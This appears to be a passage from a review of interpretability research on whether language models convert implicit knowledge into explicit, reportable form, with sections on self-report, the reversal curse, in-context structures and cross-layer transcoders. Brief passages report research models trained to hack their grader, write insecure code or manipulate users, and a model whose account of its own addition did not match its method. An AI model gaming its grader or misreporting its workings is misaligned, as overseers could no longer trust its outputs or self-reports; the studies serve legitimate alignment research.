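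In another task, 19 functions, such as x + 14, had random six-letter names, and GPT-3.5 saw only their inputs and outputs. It could then write a correct definition for most of the simple ones, but it struggled with those that both multiply and add. It was also poor at applying one function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6%. In the hardest task, the functions had no names. Each model learned from a mixture of two functions and had to pick them out of five, which it did poorly, though better than chance.

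GPT-3.5 probably inferred the rules during training, rather than memorising the examples and working out the rules only when asked. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead, the model did worse on every task than it had after training on them, and essentially failed on three.

As far as behaviour can show, these results pass the test of outside use. The models also state the rule without having been trained to. The one exception is that training on some of the functions included practice at composition and addition. But GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris. The simplest change training could make is to move the vector for "City 50337" close to the one for "Paris", so that the model could answer the questions about countries and food from existing knowledge. In that case it would have learned a new label for an old concept. The functions are a little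 further from anything the model already had, since it also learned unusual ones such as x + 883. OpenAI does not release the models' weights, so Treutlein and colleagues could not check whether the format had changed. They also did not report whether the models could predict distances well before they could name the city, as the test of prior skill requires.

### Describing a behaviour after only practising it

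Models can also describe habits they acquired in training, as Jan Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same three behaviours to find out how little training this ability requires. One model learned to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation until the other person said a chosen word, such as "ring". The researchers then asked the models whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, and which word they wanted the user to say.

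They fine-tuned just one layer, with an adapter that changes the layer's output from Wx to

Wx + αb(a·x)

Here W stays fixed, α is a constant, and training sets only the vectors a and b. The change always points along b, and only its size varies with the input. This was enough for the model to describe the behaviour in 100% of answers about gambles and 85% of answers about code. For the two words the researchers tested, the figures were 66% and 56%. They then replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, added to the activations and chosen only to make the trained behaviour more likely. The model described itself about as accurately as before.

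One direction therefore drives both the behaviour and the description. The intervention links the report to the skill and meets the requirement of outside use, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A vector that tilts the whole model towards risk will make it choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when offered "risk" or "safety". The model doesn't need to convert anything from an implicit form into an explicit one to do this. The vectors were also specific to each behaviour. The one for gambles produced accurate descriptions of insecure code only about 20% of the time, and the reverse transfer worked about 10% of the time.

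A model's report about itself can be accurate just because most AI assistants behave alike. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore compares what models say about themselves with predictions based only on other models' measured behaviour or a generic description of an assistant. It concludes that the models have a theory of how AI systems behave but no real model of themselves. When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, the models estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than a generic agent's. After further training, a model's description of itself still partly matched how it had behaved before that training.

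That last finding is hard to reconcile with *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), in which GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful after training that made it so, and as less harmful after training that reversed the effect. Perhaps broad changes in character show up in self-ratings more readily than specific habits do.

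The most careful positive result is from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), as reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They trained models to weigh the attributes of options in particular ways when choosing between them, then asked the models how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlations between the stated and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50 in the two models, so the reports accounted for 25% to 30% of the variation. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 on other kinds of choices. It also improved the models' reports of weights they had before any of this training.

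Correlations like these cannot show whether the report draws on the representation behind the choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests for that link directly. Some models in its experiments gave faithful reports after training on decisions alone. Tests that disabled layers or traced their influence indicated that these models represented the preferences in the same place as the apparent machinery for self-report. This study comes closer than the others to meeting the test of reportability. However, it covers only simple preferences in one family of models, and it can distinguish groups of faithful and unfaithful models but not individual ones.

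Most fine-tuned models say little about their learned behaviours without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3 models. At every model size, under 10% of answers to general questions revealed the behaviour. They then trained one adapter on many such models to make each state its own behaviour. When they added it to models with behaviours not included in the adapter's training, the rate rose to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest.

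The adapter fails the test of origin because training rewarded this kind of report. But it had never learned what these particular models did, so the information must have come from their weights, in a form that a small change could turn into words. One model had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. With the adapter, this model reported 16 of 52 related habits, compared with 2 without it. It never reported the aim that connected them, which was to get a high grade.

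### Claude's account of its own addition

A model's explanation of how it adds can differ from how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another looks up the last digit, which is 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

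Some of the lookup features were also active in text that involves an unstated sum, such as a journal citation where the year can be calculated from the volume number. The model therefore uses this knowledge for several purposes but cannot state it. The same is true of knowledge at Karmiloff-Smith's level E1, although nobody has shown that Haiku reached that level by redescribing an earlier skill. Haiku's explanation of how it adds probably comes from the many explanations of addition in its training text.

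*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after the answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The explanation might also draw on a cause without mentioning it, so an omission proves little. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computed the sum but not how it produced the explanation, so they showed that the explanation was wrong but not what the model had based it on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives another reason for such mismatches. A model may find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144, calculating, and matching similar problems all at once, while a written explanation has to go through steps in order.

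### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can fail to use a fact outside the form in which they learned it, and researchers first noticed one such failure with facts about people. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

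A very simple memory shows how this can happen. Let a be the vector for the person and b the vector for the film, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Training that predicts b after a can store the fact in a weight matrix as W = baᵀ. The name then retrieves the film:

Wa = b(a·a) = b

But the film retrieves nothing:

Wb = b(a·b) = 0

The fact is still in the weights, because Wᵀb = a. Anyone with access to W can recover a from b by multiplying by Wᵀ, but the network only multiplies by W. Real models are more complicated, but *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) mentions an earlier analysis that traced the reversal curse to an asymmetry in the weights.

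Some training methods reduce or overcome the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that Llama scored 0% on reversed facts, while GLM, which was trained on a different objective, scored about 80%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Work on the identity bridge overcomes the curse in ordinary left-to-right models by adding regularising examples to the training data.

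A model that answers correctly in both directions could still be using two separate memories. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with training objectives that hide words anywhere in the text for the model to restore. The model could answer in reverse only if training had explicitly made it predict the person as well as the description. Linear probes and distances between representations suggested that the model stored the two directions as distinct entries. Karmiloff-Smith warned about this, since many separate copies of a procedure can look like one general concept. The study was small, and its results are consistent with two entries but don't prove that they exist.

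In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 could work out x from f(x) after being trained only on the other direction, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it used what it already knew about inverting functions. There is no such general method for getting from a film to an invented director.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found an even more basic failure. They trained models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of these people, and tested them on the other half. According to a companion paper in the series, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when each biography had appeared in a single version, and 96.6% when it had appeared in five wordings with the sentences in varying order.

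The models had memorised the biographies in both cases, and the probes show why only some could use what they had memorised. When the wording varied, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the vector at the person's name, which is where a question about that person starts. Without the variety, the details were spread over other words of the biography, and a model could reach them only by reciting it from the start.

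Further training on questions did not fix this, but when questions were mixed in from the start, accuracy was above 85% even with one version of each biography. This counts against Karmiloff-Smith's claim that mastery triggers redescription, because the models that failed had mastered the text. It fits Scutt and O'Hara's reply that the need to use knowledge elsewhere drives the change. Gradient descent does not push a network to reorganise knowledge that already gives a low error, so the network may lack whatever makes children do it.

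### An intermediate answer that comes too late

Sometimes the model produces the representation it needs, but at the wrong depth. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied thousands of such questions in six open models. They copied the vector at the word corresponding to "Imagine" into a different prompt that made the model describe what the vector represented. In 41% to 78% of cases, the description named the intermediate person, usually from an early layer onwards. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate person appeared at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17.

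The team was most interested in questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They suspected that the intermediate answer, Lennon, appeared only after the layers that store facts about him. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer did appear later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but the difference was mostly small. Their back-patching experiment is a better test. They recorded a vector at a late layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same word in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures.

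These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has about 500 pairs. In the successful cases, the vector worked in the earlier layer without any conversion, so its format was already usable and the model had only computed it too late. The model passes the test of prior skill but fails the test of outside use, and moving one vector can make it pass both. Later models have less trouble with two-step questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers almost perfectly through J-space.

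### Structures learned from the prompt

A model can also learn a structure without any change to its weights. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk across it, the task that Hosseini and colleagues later adapted. The researchers averaged the vectors for each word and found that, with enough context, the averages arranged themselves in the shape of the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

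E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. For three words in a row, placed at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Moving the middle word to 2 and the last to 1 gives 4 + 1 = 5, though the words still occupy the same three positions.

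Llama's energy reached its minimum shortly before its next-word predictions improved sharply. The researchers also arranged the days of the week around a ring in a scrambled order, and the model learned to predict using this new order. The calendar order stayed in the two directions with the most variance and the new order appeared in the next two, so the new order had not overwritten the old one.

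That leaves open whether the model can use the grid for anything except continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a context if it is present but has no causal effect on the response. They call it flexibly deployable if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that created it, which is nearly the same as the test of outside use.

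In one experiment, four open models read a walk through words arranged in a grid or another layout, then a few examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid and generally lower on other layouts. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the obstacle. Even predicting the next step of the walk became much harder when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to continue it in its reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The grid was just as clear in the models' vectors with or without this break.

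The leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reason in writing before answering. They did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models tested scored perfectly once they had the coordinates.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found a way round this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Before the question, they showed the model up to 32 solved examples. Each example had its own walk on a grid, with the words in different places. No example shared the question's layout, so the model could not get the answer by copying. Accuracy rose on all five layouts they tried, and the method also helped with ARC-AGI puzzles, web tasks and Othello.

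Inside the models, a linear probe read the grid equally well with and without examples, as long as the researchers trained a new probe for each condition. A probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, so the grid had moved to other directions. Removing the grid from the vectors also did more damage, relative to removing a random part of the same size, when there were examples. The information had apparently moved to where the later layers could read it, a change of format that a freshly trained probe would miss.

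Matsutani and colleagues also report that the average shift was nearly perpendicular to the plane containing the grid. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random vector in a model with 2,560 dimensions makes an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane. They rightly rely more on the failure of the transferred probes. They also acknowledge that part of the gain comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate words.

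Stating a structure may work better than demonstrating it. In *Context Is King* (2026), a stated rule determined whether the vectors for a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree, even in prompts without a question about structure. When the rule contradicted what the model had learned in training, the vectors followed the rule. In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model only added the scrambled order of the week to the calendar order. Interventions in *Context Is King* showed that the model used the new arrangement. This passes the test of outside use, but the prompt supplied the explicit form, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can produce one itself.

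### Measuring whether a representation is abstract

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a measure of abstraction from neuroscience. People and language models played a game with four nonsense words. The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and is told whether the answer was correct. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who has understood that the answers reverse together can switch all of them after one mistake, while a player who has learned each word separately has to relearn all four.

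To find out whether a model represents the current rule separately from the words, researchers train a linear reader to tell the two rules apart using some of the words and test it on others. They call its accuracy on the other words cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Suppose each state of the game is a point with three coordinates. For the word "baf", the second coordinate is 0 under one rule and 1 under the other. For "teq", the third coordinate marks the rule in the same way. A reader trained on both words can add the two coordinates and always be right. A reader trained only on "baf" uses the second coordinate, which never changes for "teq", so it is right half the time on "teq". The rule is therefore readable but not abstract. If the second coordinate marked the rule for both words, CCGP would be 100%.

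In sessions where a model switched after one mistake, CCGP for the rule was 0.85, compared with 0.75 in other sessions. The words themselves were almost perfectly readable in both. But just before each new word appeared, CCGP was already about 0.90 in the sessions where the model failed to switch. The model therefore did not use an abstract representation of the rule that was available to it, much like with Lepori and colleagues' grids.

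When Zeng and Wang trained the model on sequences from the game, the share of sessions with a quick switch rose from 16% to 76%, and CCGP rose too. They also tried training only the geometry, with no practice at predicting the game, by pushing the vector from one rule to the other to point the same way in every situation. This raised the share to 43%. It helped when applied to the middle or upper layers but had little effect in the lower ones. The result supports a causal role for the geometry, but as with Llama's helix in the line-breaking task, the training may have changed more than the geometry.

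The changed format is well documented here, and the rule transfers to words the player has not seen since the switch. Those words belong to the same game, so this is a modest kind of outside use. The second intervention also fails the test of origin, because the researchers chose the shape.

### Concepts that people took from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network for concepts that human players lack. They extracted candidate concepts, found positions that illustrated each one, and showed these positions to four top grandmasters. All four became better at solving positions of that kind.

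AlphaZero clearly had the prior skill, but it was the researchers who put its knowledge into a form that other people could use. AlphaZero cannot describe the concepts or apply them to anything except choosing moves. The study is good evidence that a network can contain knowledge that people had not learned but could, and that somebody outside the network can make it usable. With only four players, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice on similar positions.

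## Following features from layer to layer with learned dictionaries

Most of the experiments so far began with something the researchers already had in mind, such as a character count or the name of a country. With a learned dictionary, training finds the features and people work out afterwards what each one responds to, so this method can reveal conversions that nobody thought to look for. But a conversion happens between layers, and the simplest dictionaries each cover only one layer.

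### What each dictionary reads and reconstructs

The simplest kind is the sparse autoencoder. It writes an activation vector a as

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + ε

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is its strength on this input. ε is the part of a that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An encoder matrix computes the strengths from a, and the directions are the columns of a decoder matrix. Training makes ε small, while a sparsity penalty keeps almost all the strengths at zero on any one input.

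A transcoder has the same two matrices as an autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so each feature reads from one direction and writes to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends autoencoders for the residual stream and transcoders for MLPs.

Both kinds need a separate dictionary for each layer, so a concept that persists for ten layers appears in ten dictionaries. Crosscoders avoid this repetition by giving each feature one strength and a different direction for each layer they cover. Shi and colleagues describe one variant that reads all its layers at once and others that read one layer and write to that layer and the later ones. The cross-layer transcoder applies the idea to MLPs.

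| Dictionary | Reads | Reconstructs | Sparsity cost of a lasting concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations | One active feature per layer |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | That MLP's output | One active feature per MLP that works on it |
| Crosscoder | Activations at one or more layers | Activations at several layers | One active feature in all |
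| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones | One active feature, plus a little for each layer it writes to |

Ameisen and colleagues train their cross-layer transcoder by minimising

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_ℓi‖ x_ℓi)

Here y_ℓ is the true output of the MLP at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the sum of what all features from layer ℓ and earlier write to that layer. x_ℓi is the strength of feature i at layer ℓ, and W_ℓi is that feature's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, joined into one vector. The constants λ and c set how heavily activity is penalized. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately strong one, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

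### A concept that turns by 60 degrees

Suppose the MLP in layer 1 detects a concept with strength f and writes it along the direction (1, 0). The MLP in layer 2 reads that direction and adds f × (−0.5, 0.87). The residual stream now contains f × (0.5, 0.87), so the concept's direction has turned by 60 degrees and has a cosine of 0.5 with the old one. A linear probe trained separately at each layer recovers f equally well. An attention head that reads only along (1, 0) gets f after layer 1 and half of f after layer 2.

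Separate autoencoders find one feature after each layer. The two features have the same strength on every input, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which could mean that they represent the same concept or merely related ones. Separate transcoders show the conversion most directly, because the layer 2 transcoder has a feature that reads (1, 0) and writes (−0.5, 0.87). A crosscoder needs only one feature, with the direction (1, 0) after layer 1 and (0.5, 0.87) after layer 2. The angle between these directions shows the turn, but no feature represents the step that caused it.

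A cross-layer transcoder can also use just one feature, which reads the concept at layer 1 and writes (1, 0) to the first MLP's output and (−0.5, 0.87) to the second's. Its joined decoder vector has length √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is λ tanh(1.41cf), whereas two separate features would have a total penalty of 2λ tanh(cf). The single feature's penalty is about 30% lower when f is small and 50% lower when f is large. Both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so training favours the single feature, and the resulting description omits the step in which layer 2 reads the old direction.

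The same reasoning predicts how each dictionary would handle other changes between an earlier and a later layer. Real dictionaries are messier than this.

| Change | Separate autoencoders | Separate transcoders | Crosscoder that reads all layers | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Two features with similar directions | None, or one at each MLP that amplifies it | One feature, same direction twice | One early feature |
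| Rotates | Two features with different directions | One that reads the old direction and writes the correction | One feature, two directions | One early feature that also writes the correction |
| Splits | One feature, then two | Two that read the old direction and the context | Two features with the same early direction | Two late features, or two early ones if the context is already there |
| Merges | Two features, then one | One that reads both, or two that write the same thing | Two features with the same late direction | Two early features that write the same thing |
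| First appears | A late feature without a match | One that reads the ingredients | One feature with almost no early direction | A late feature, or early ones that write the result |

The row on splitting can be misleading because a crosscoder that reads all its layers at once can use the later layer to decide which of its two features is active. The split then seems to happen in an earlier layer than it does. Variants that read a single layer avoid this.

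Researchers who train a separate dictionary for each layer must match features across layers afterwards, and may match them wrongly. A shared dictionary removes the matching step, but it may hide the change of format they are looking for by representing both formats as a single feature.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared about 16,000 features per layer in the open model Gemma 2 2B. They searched for the one-to-one pairing between layers that minimises the total squared distance between the paired features' weights, after rescaling because activations grow with depth. A language model then judged whether the written descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. From about layer 10 onwards, they could skip a layer by replacing each active feature with its partner and decoding the result as the next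 layer's activation, and the model's predictions hardly suffered. Features stayed recognisably similar for about five layers.

In the first layers, almost no paired features had the same meaning. The researchers mainly blame the dictionaries, which varied a lot in how many features were active, and choosing dictionaries with similar sparsity improved the match. But in other models, early layers also join word pieces and look up facts, so some of the failures could be real conversions. The pairing cannot distinguish these from failures caused by bad dictionaries. It also cannot represent a feature splitting or merging, since every feature gets exactly one partner.

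Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped that restriction. They compared each feature in the residual stream after a layer with the features in the stream before the layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output, and recorded the highest cosine similarity for each of the three. A high score only with the earlier stream suggests that the feature was carried over. High scores with both the earlier stream and a module suggest that the module processed the feature, and a high score only with a module suggests that the feature is new. If all the scores are low, the method doesn't explain where the feature came from.

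For the concept that turns by 60 degrees, the classification depends on what counts as a high cosine. The new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with both the old direction and what the MLP wrote, (−0.5, 0.87). The method therefore classifies the feature as processed by the MLP if the threshold is below 0.5, and as coming from nowhere if it is above. Laptev and colleagues set a different threshold for each layer. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, since random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A chance match is therefore a less likely mistake than choosing a related concept whose direction happens to be closer.

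The cosines carried some information about how the model works. They broadly matched which features were active together, and removing a feature's best match switched the feature off much more reliably than removing a match picked at random from the top five. In Gemma, MLPs added new features less often after layer 18, and most features were carried forward.

Co-activation, the other common basis for matching, needs a large sample of text and has its own failures. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two measures can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two features can point in the same direction and never be active on the same input, or always be active together and point in perpendicular directions. Their measure of co-activation is

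ρ = E[xy] / √(E[x²] E[y²])

where x and y are the two features' strengths. If one feature in the first dictionary corresponds to two in the second, each active on half of its inputs, ρ is only √½ = 0.71 for each half, and with ten equal parts it falls to 0.32. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a perfectly clean split. Suvorikova and colleagues instead distribute each feature's activity over all its counterparts, so that in the first case each half receives 50%. They compare dictionaries for the same place in a model, which ought to be easier than comparing layers.

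Two features can match in both meaning and activity and still do different jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and to contexts about it, promote similar tokens, and are active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feeds features for colour codes in web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. The judge in Balagansky and colleagues' study worked only from descriptions, and would probably have called these two features the same.

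### How an attribution graph is built

To trace how features produce one another, Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This replacement model can run by itself, but its errors accumulate, so they corrected it for each prompt by adding the error ε back at every layer and position and fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

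An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A = x_s w

where x_s is the source's strength and w is how strongly the target responds to what the source writes, directly or through the frozen attention heads. Because everything between features is linear, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature with a total input of 5 receives 3 from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 1 from an error node, then one fifth of its input has no explanation.

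Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step adds up each node's influence on the output along all paths and keeps the most influential nodes. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

### How much of the computation it captures

The largest dictionary for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each position, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Without the corrections, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. To exclude easy cases, the test used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

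Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the nodes' importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement scores is probably due mostly to the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths. If errors supply 20% of the input at every node, 64% of the influence can be traced back to the tokens along a path of two steps, but only 41% along a path of four.

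Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths. On a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Models need such chains because the residual stream often grows with depth, so a feature that is not amplified fades relative to the rest. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

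The advantage varies between studies. A 2025 joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) found cross-layer transcoders generally but not dramatically better on GPT-2 at equal numbers of parameters. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between the two types in an image model. Both worked well in late layers but performed worse when they replaced every MLP.

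An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches it stops. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The other large gap is that the graph does not explain why heads attend where they do, because the attention weights are frozen. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because "Aunt" stood before it. The graph also omits features that mattered because something kept them inactive.

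Interventions on the original model partly confirm the graphs. Across 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. After a disturbance, the corrected replacement and the original changed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8), but their changes became less similar in deeper layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their usual test confirms direct edges almost automatically, because it keeps the attention weights the same and changes exactly what the source feature writes. Only effects that pass through an intermediate feature can show that the graph is wrong.

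### Are cross-layer transcoders pushed towards the wrong circuit?

In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that cross-layer transcoders have a general bias towards skipping intermediate steps, which would fit the lost Denmark exchange. It tested this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both are true. Separate transcoders recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed every output perfectly with no active features in the second layer, using eight first-layer features as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. However, the real network no longer computes the answer if its second-layer neuron is removed.

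The cause is the reduced penalty in the 60-degree example. Writing to k layers with equally long vectors multiplies the length of the joined vector by only √k, while k separate features incur k times the penalty. The paper also reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers.

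The two types could also lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B can recite a well-known software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs working with one for forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such verb feature and suggested plain memorisation.

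The toy network is convincing evidence of what can happen, because its true mechanism is known. However, it has only 16 possible inputs. A lookup table for ordinary language would be far larger, which should make the shortcut less likely. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and separate transcoders are not a safe reference either, because an ordinary transcoder can also match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread showed this with the absolute value, which two neurons can compute as relu(x) + relu(−x).

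In the discussion that followed, one reader asked whether the missing step matters if the reconstruction is perfect. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the point of a transcoder is to teach people how the model solved the task, and that the real circuit has two steps. Another reader cared about a wrong circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange thought this test was useful but not sufficient, because two ways of multiplying can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The test may be enough for predicting behaviour, but it is not enough for studying changes of format, because the skipped step is what we want to study.

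The proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the saving. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. So the penalty may not be the whole cause, or the remedy may need more tuning.

### Curves cut into pieces

In the line-breaking study, ten dictionary features covered one smooth curve of character counts. The joint report describes a general problem in which transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. The training objective rewards keeping the information but not the shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers on a helix and evidence of addition by rotation, whereas attribution graphs for addition show a table of special cases, such as Haiku's lookup for numbers ending in 6 and 9.

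Part of this table may be in the model itself. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate representations of the two numbers, and neither can a single neuron that adds its inputs and applies a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues see the table as the necessary intermediate step. The helix and the table could both be correct descriptions of the same computation, but a graph for one prompt contains only the entries used on that prompt.

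Features represent some quantities in a more orderly way than others. Bassi and Tomar took the 20 features whose activity varied most with a given quantity in Gemma 2 2B. For bracket depth, 15 of them responded mainly to particular depths at the best layer, and four rose or fell steadily with depth. For the size of numbers, 12 were selective but none rose or fell steadily, and their responses followed no clear order. The position of a column in a table behaved like bracket depth and lay along nearly one dimension. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity forms a simple curve when it can largely be read from the current token, and a more complicated shape when the model has to combine several positions. Haiku's character count does not fit this explanation well, because it depends on the whole line and still forms a smooth curve.

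Four features were among the top 20 for more than one quantity, but all four responded mainly to the value zero. They are better described as marking the beginning of a structure than as representing a general concept of order, so they are weak evidence that the model reuses one number line for several tasks.

### Do different dictionaries find the same features?

A larger dictionary tends to break general features into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the larger the dictionary, the fewer prompts each feature covered. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature covers something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A researcher who sees one feature at an early layer and three at a later one can't tell whether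 the model split the concept or the second dictionary did. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which helps, but the groups then depend on who makes them.

Repeating the training does not give the same dictionary, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates. Suvorikova and colleagues measured, in four language models, how far dictionaries disagreed when they differed only in their random starting values. Some of the disagreement came from features with little activity, which are easy to overlook in an average. If a feature at layer 10 has no counterpart at layer 11, a second dictionary for layer 10 can serve as a check. If the feature has no counterpart there either, its absence from layer 11 is little evidence about the model.

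### Plain neurons

Using neurons avoids several of these problems, because they are already part of the model and require no extra training. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things and circuits made of neurons seemed too large. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 dictionary features explained most of a small model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

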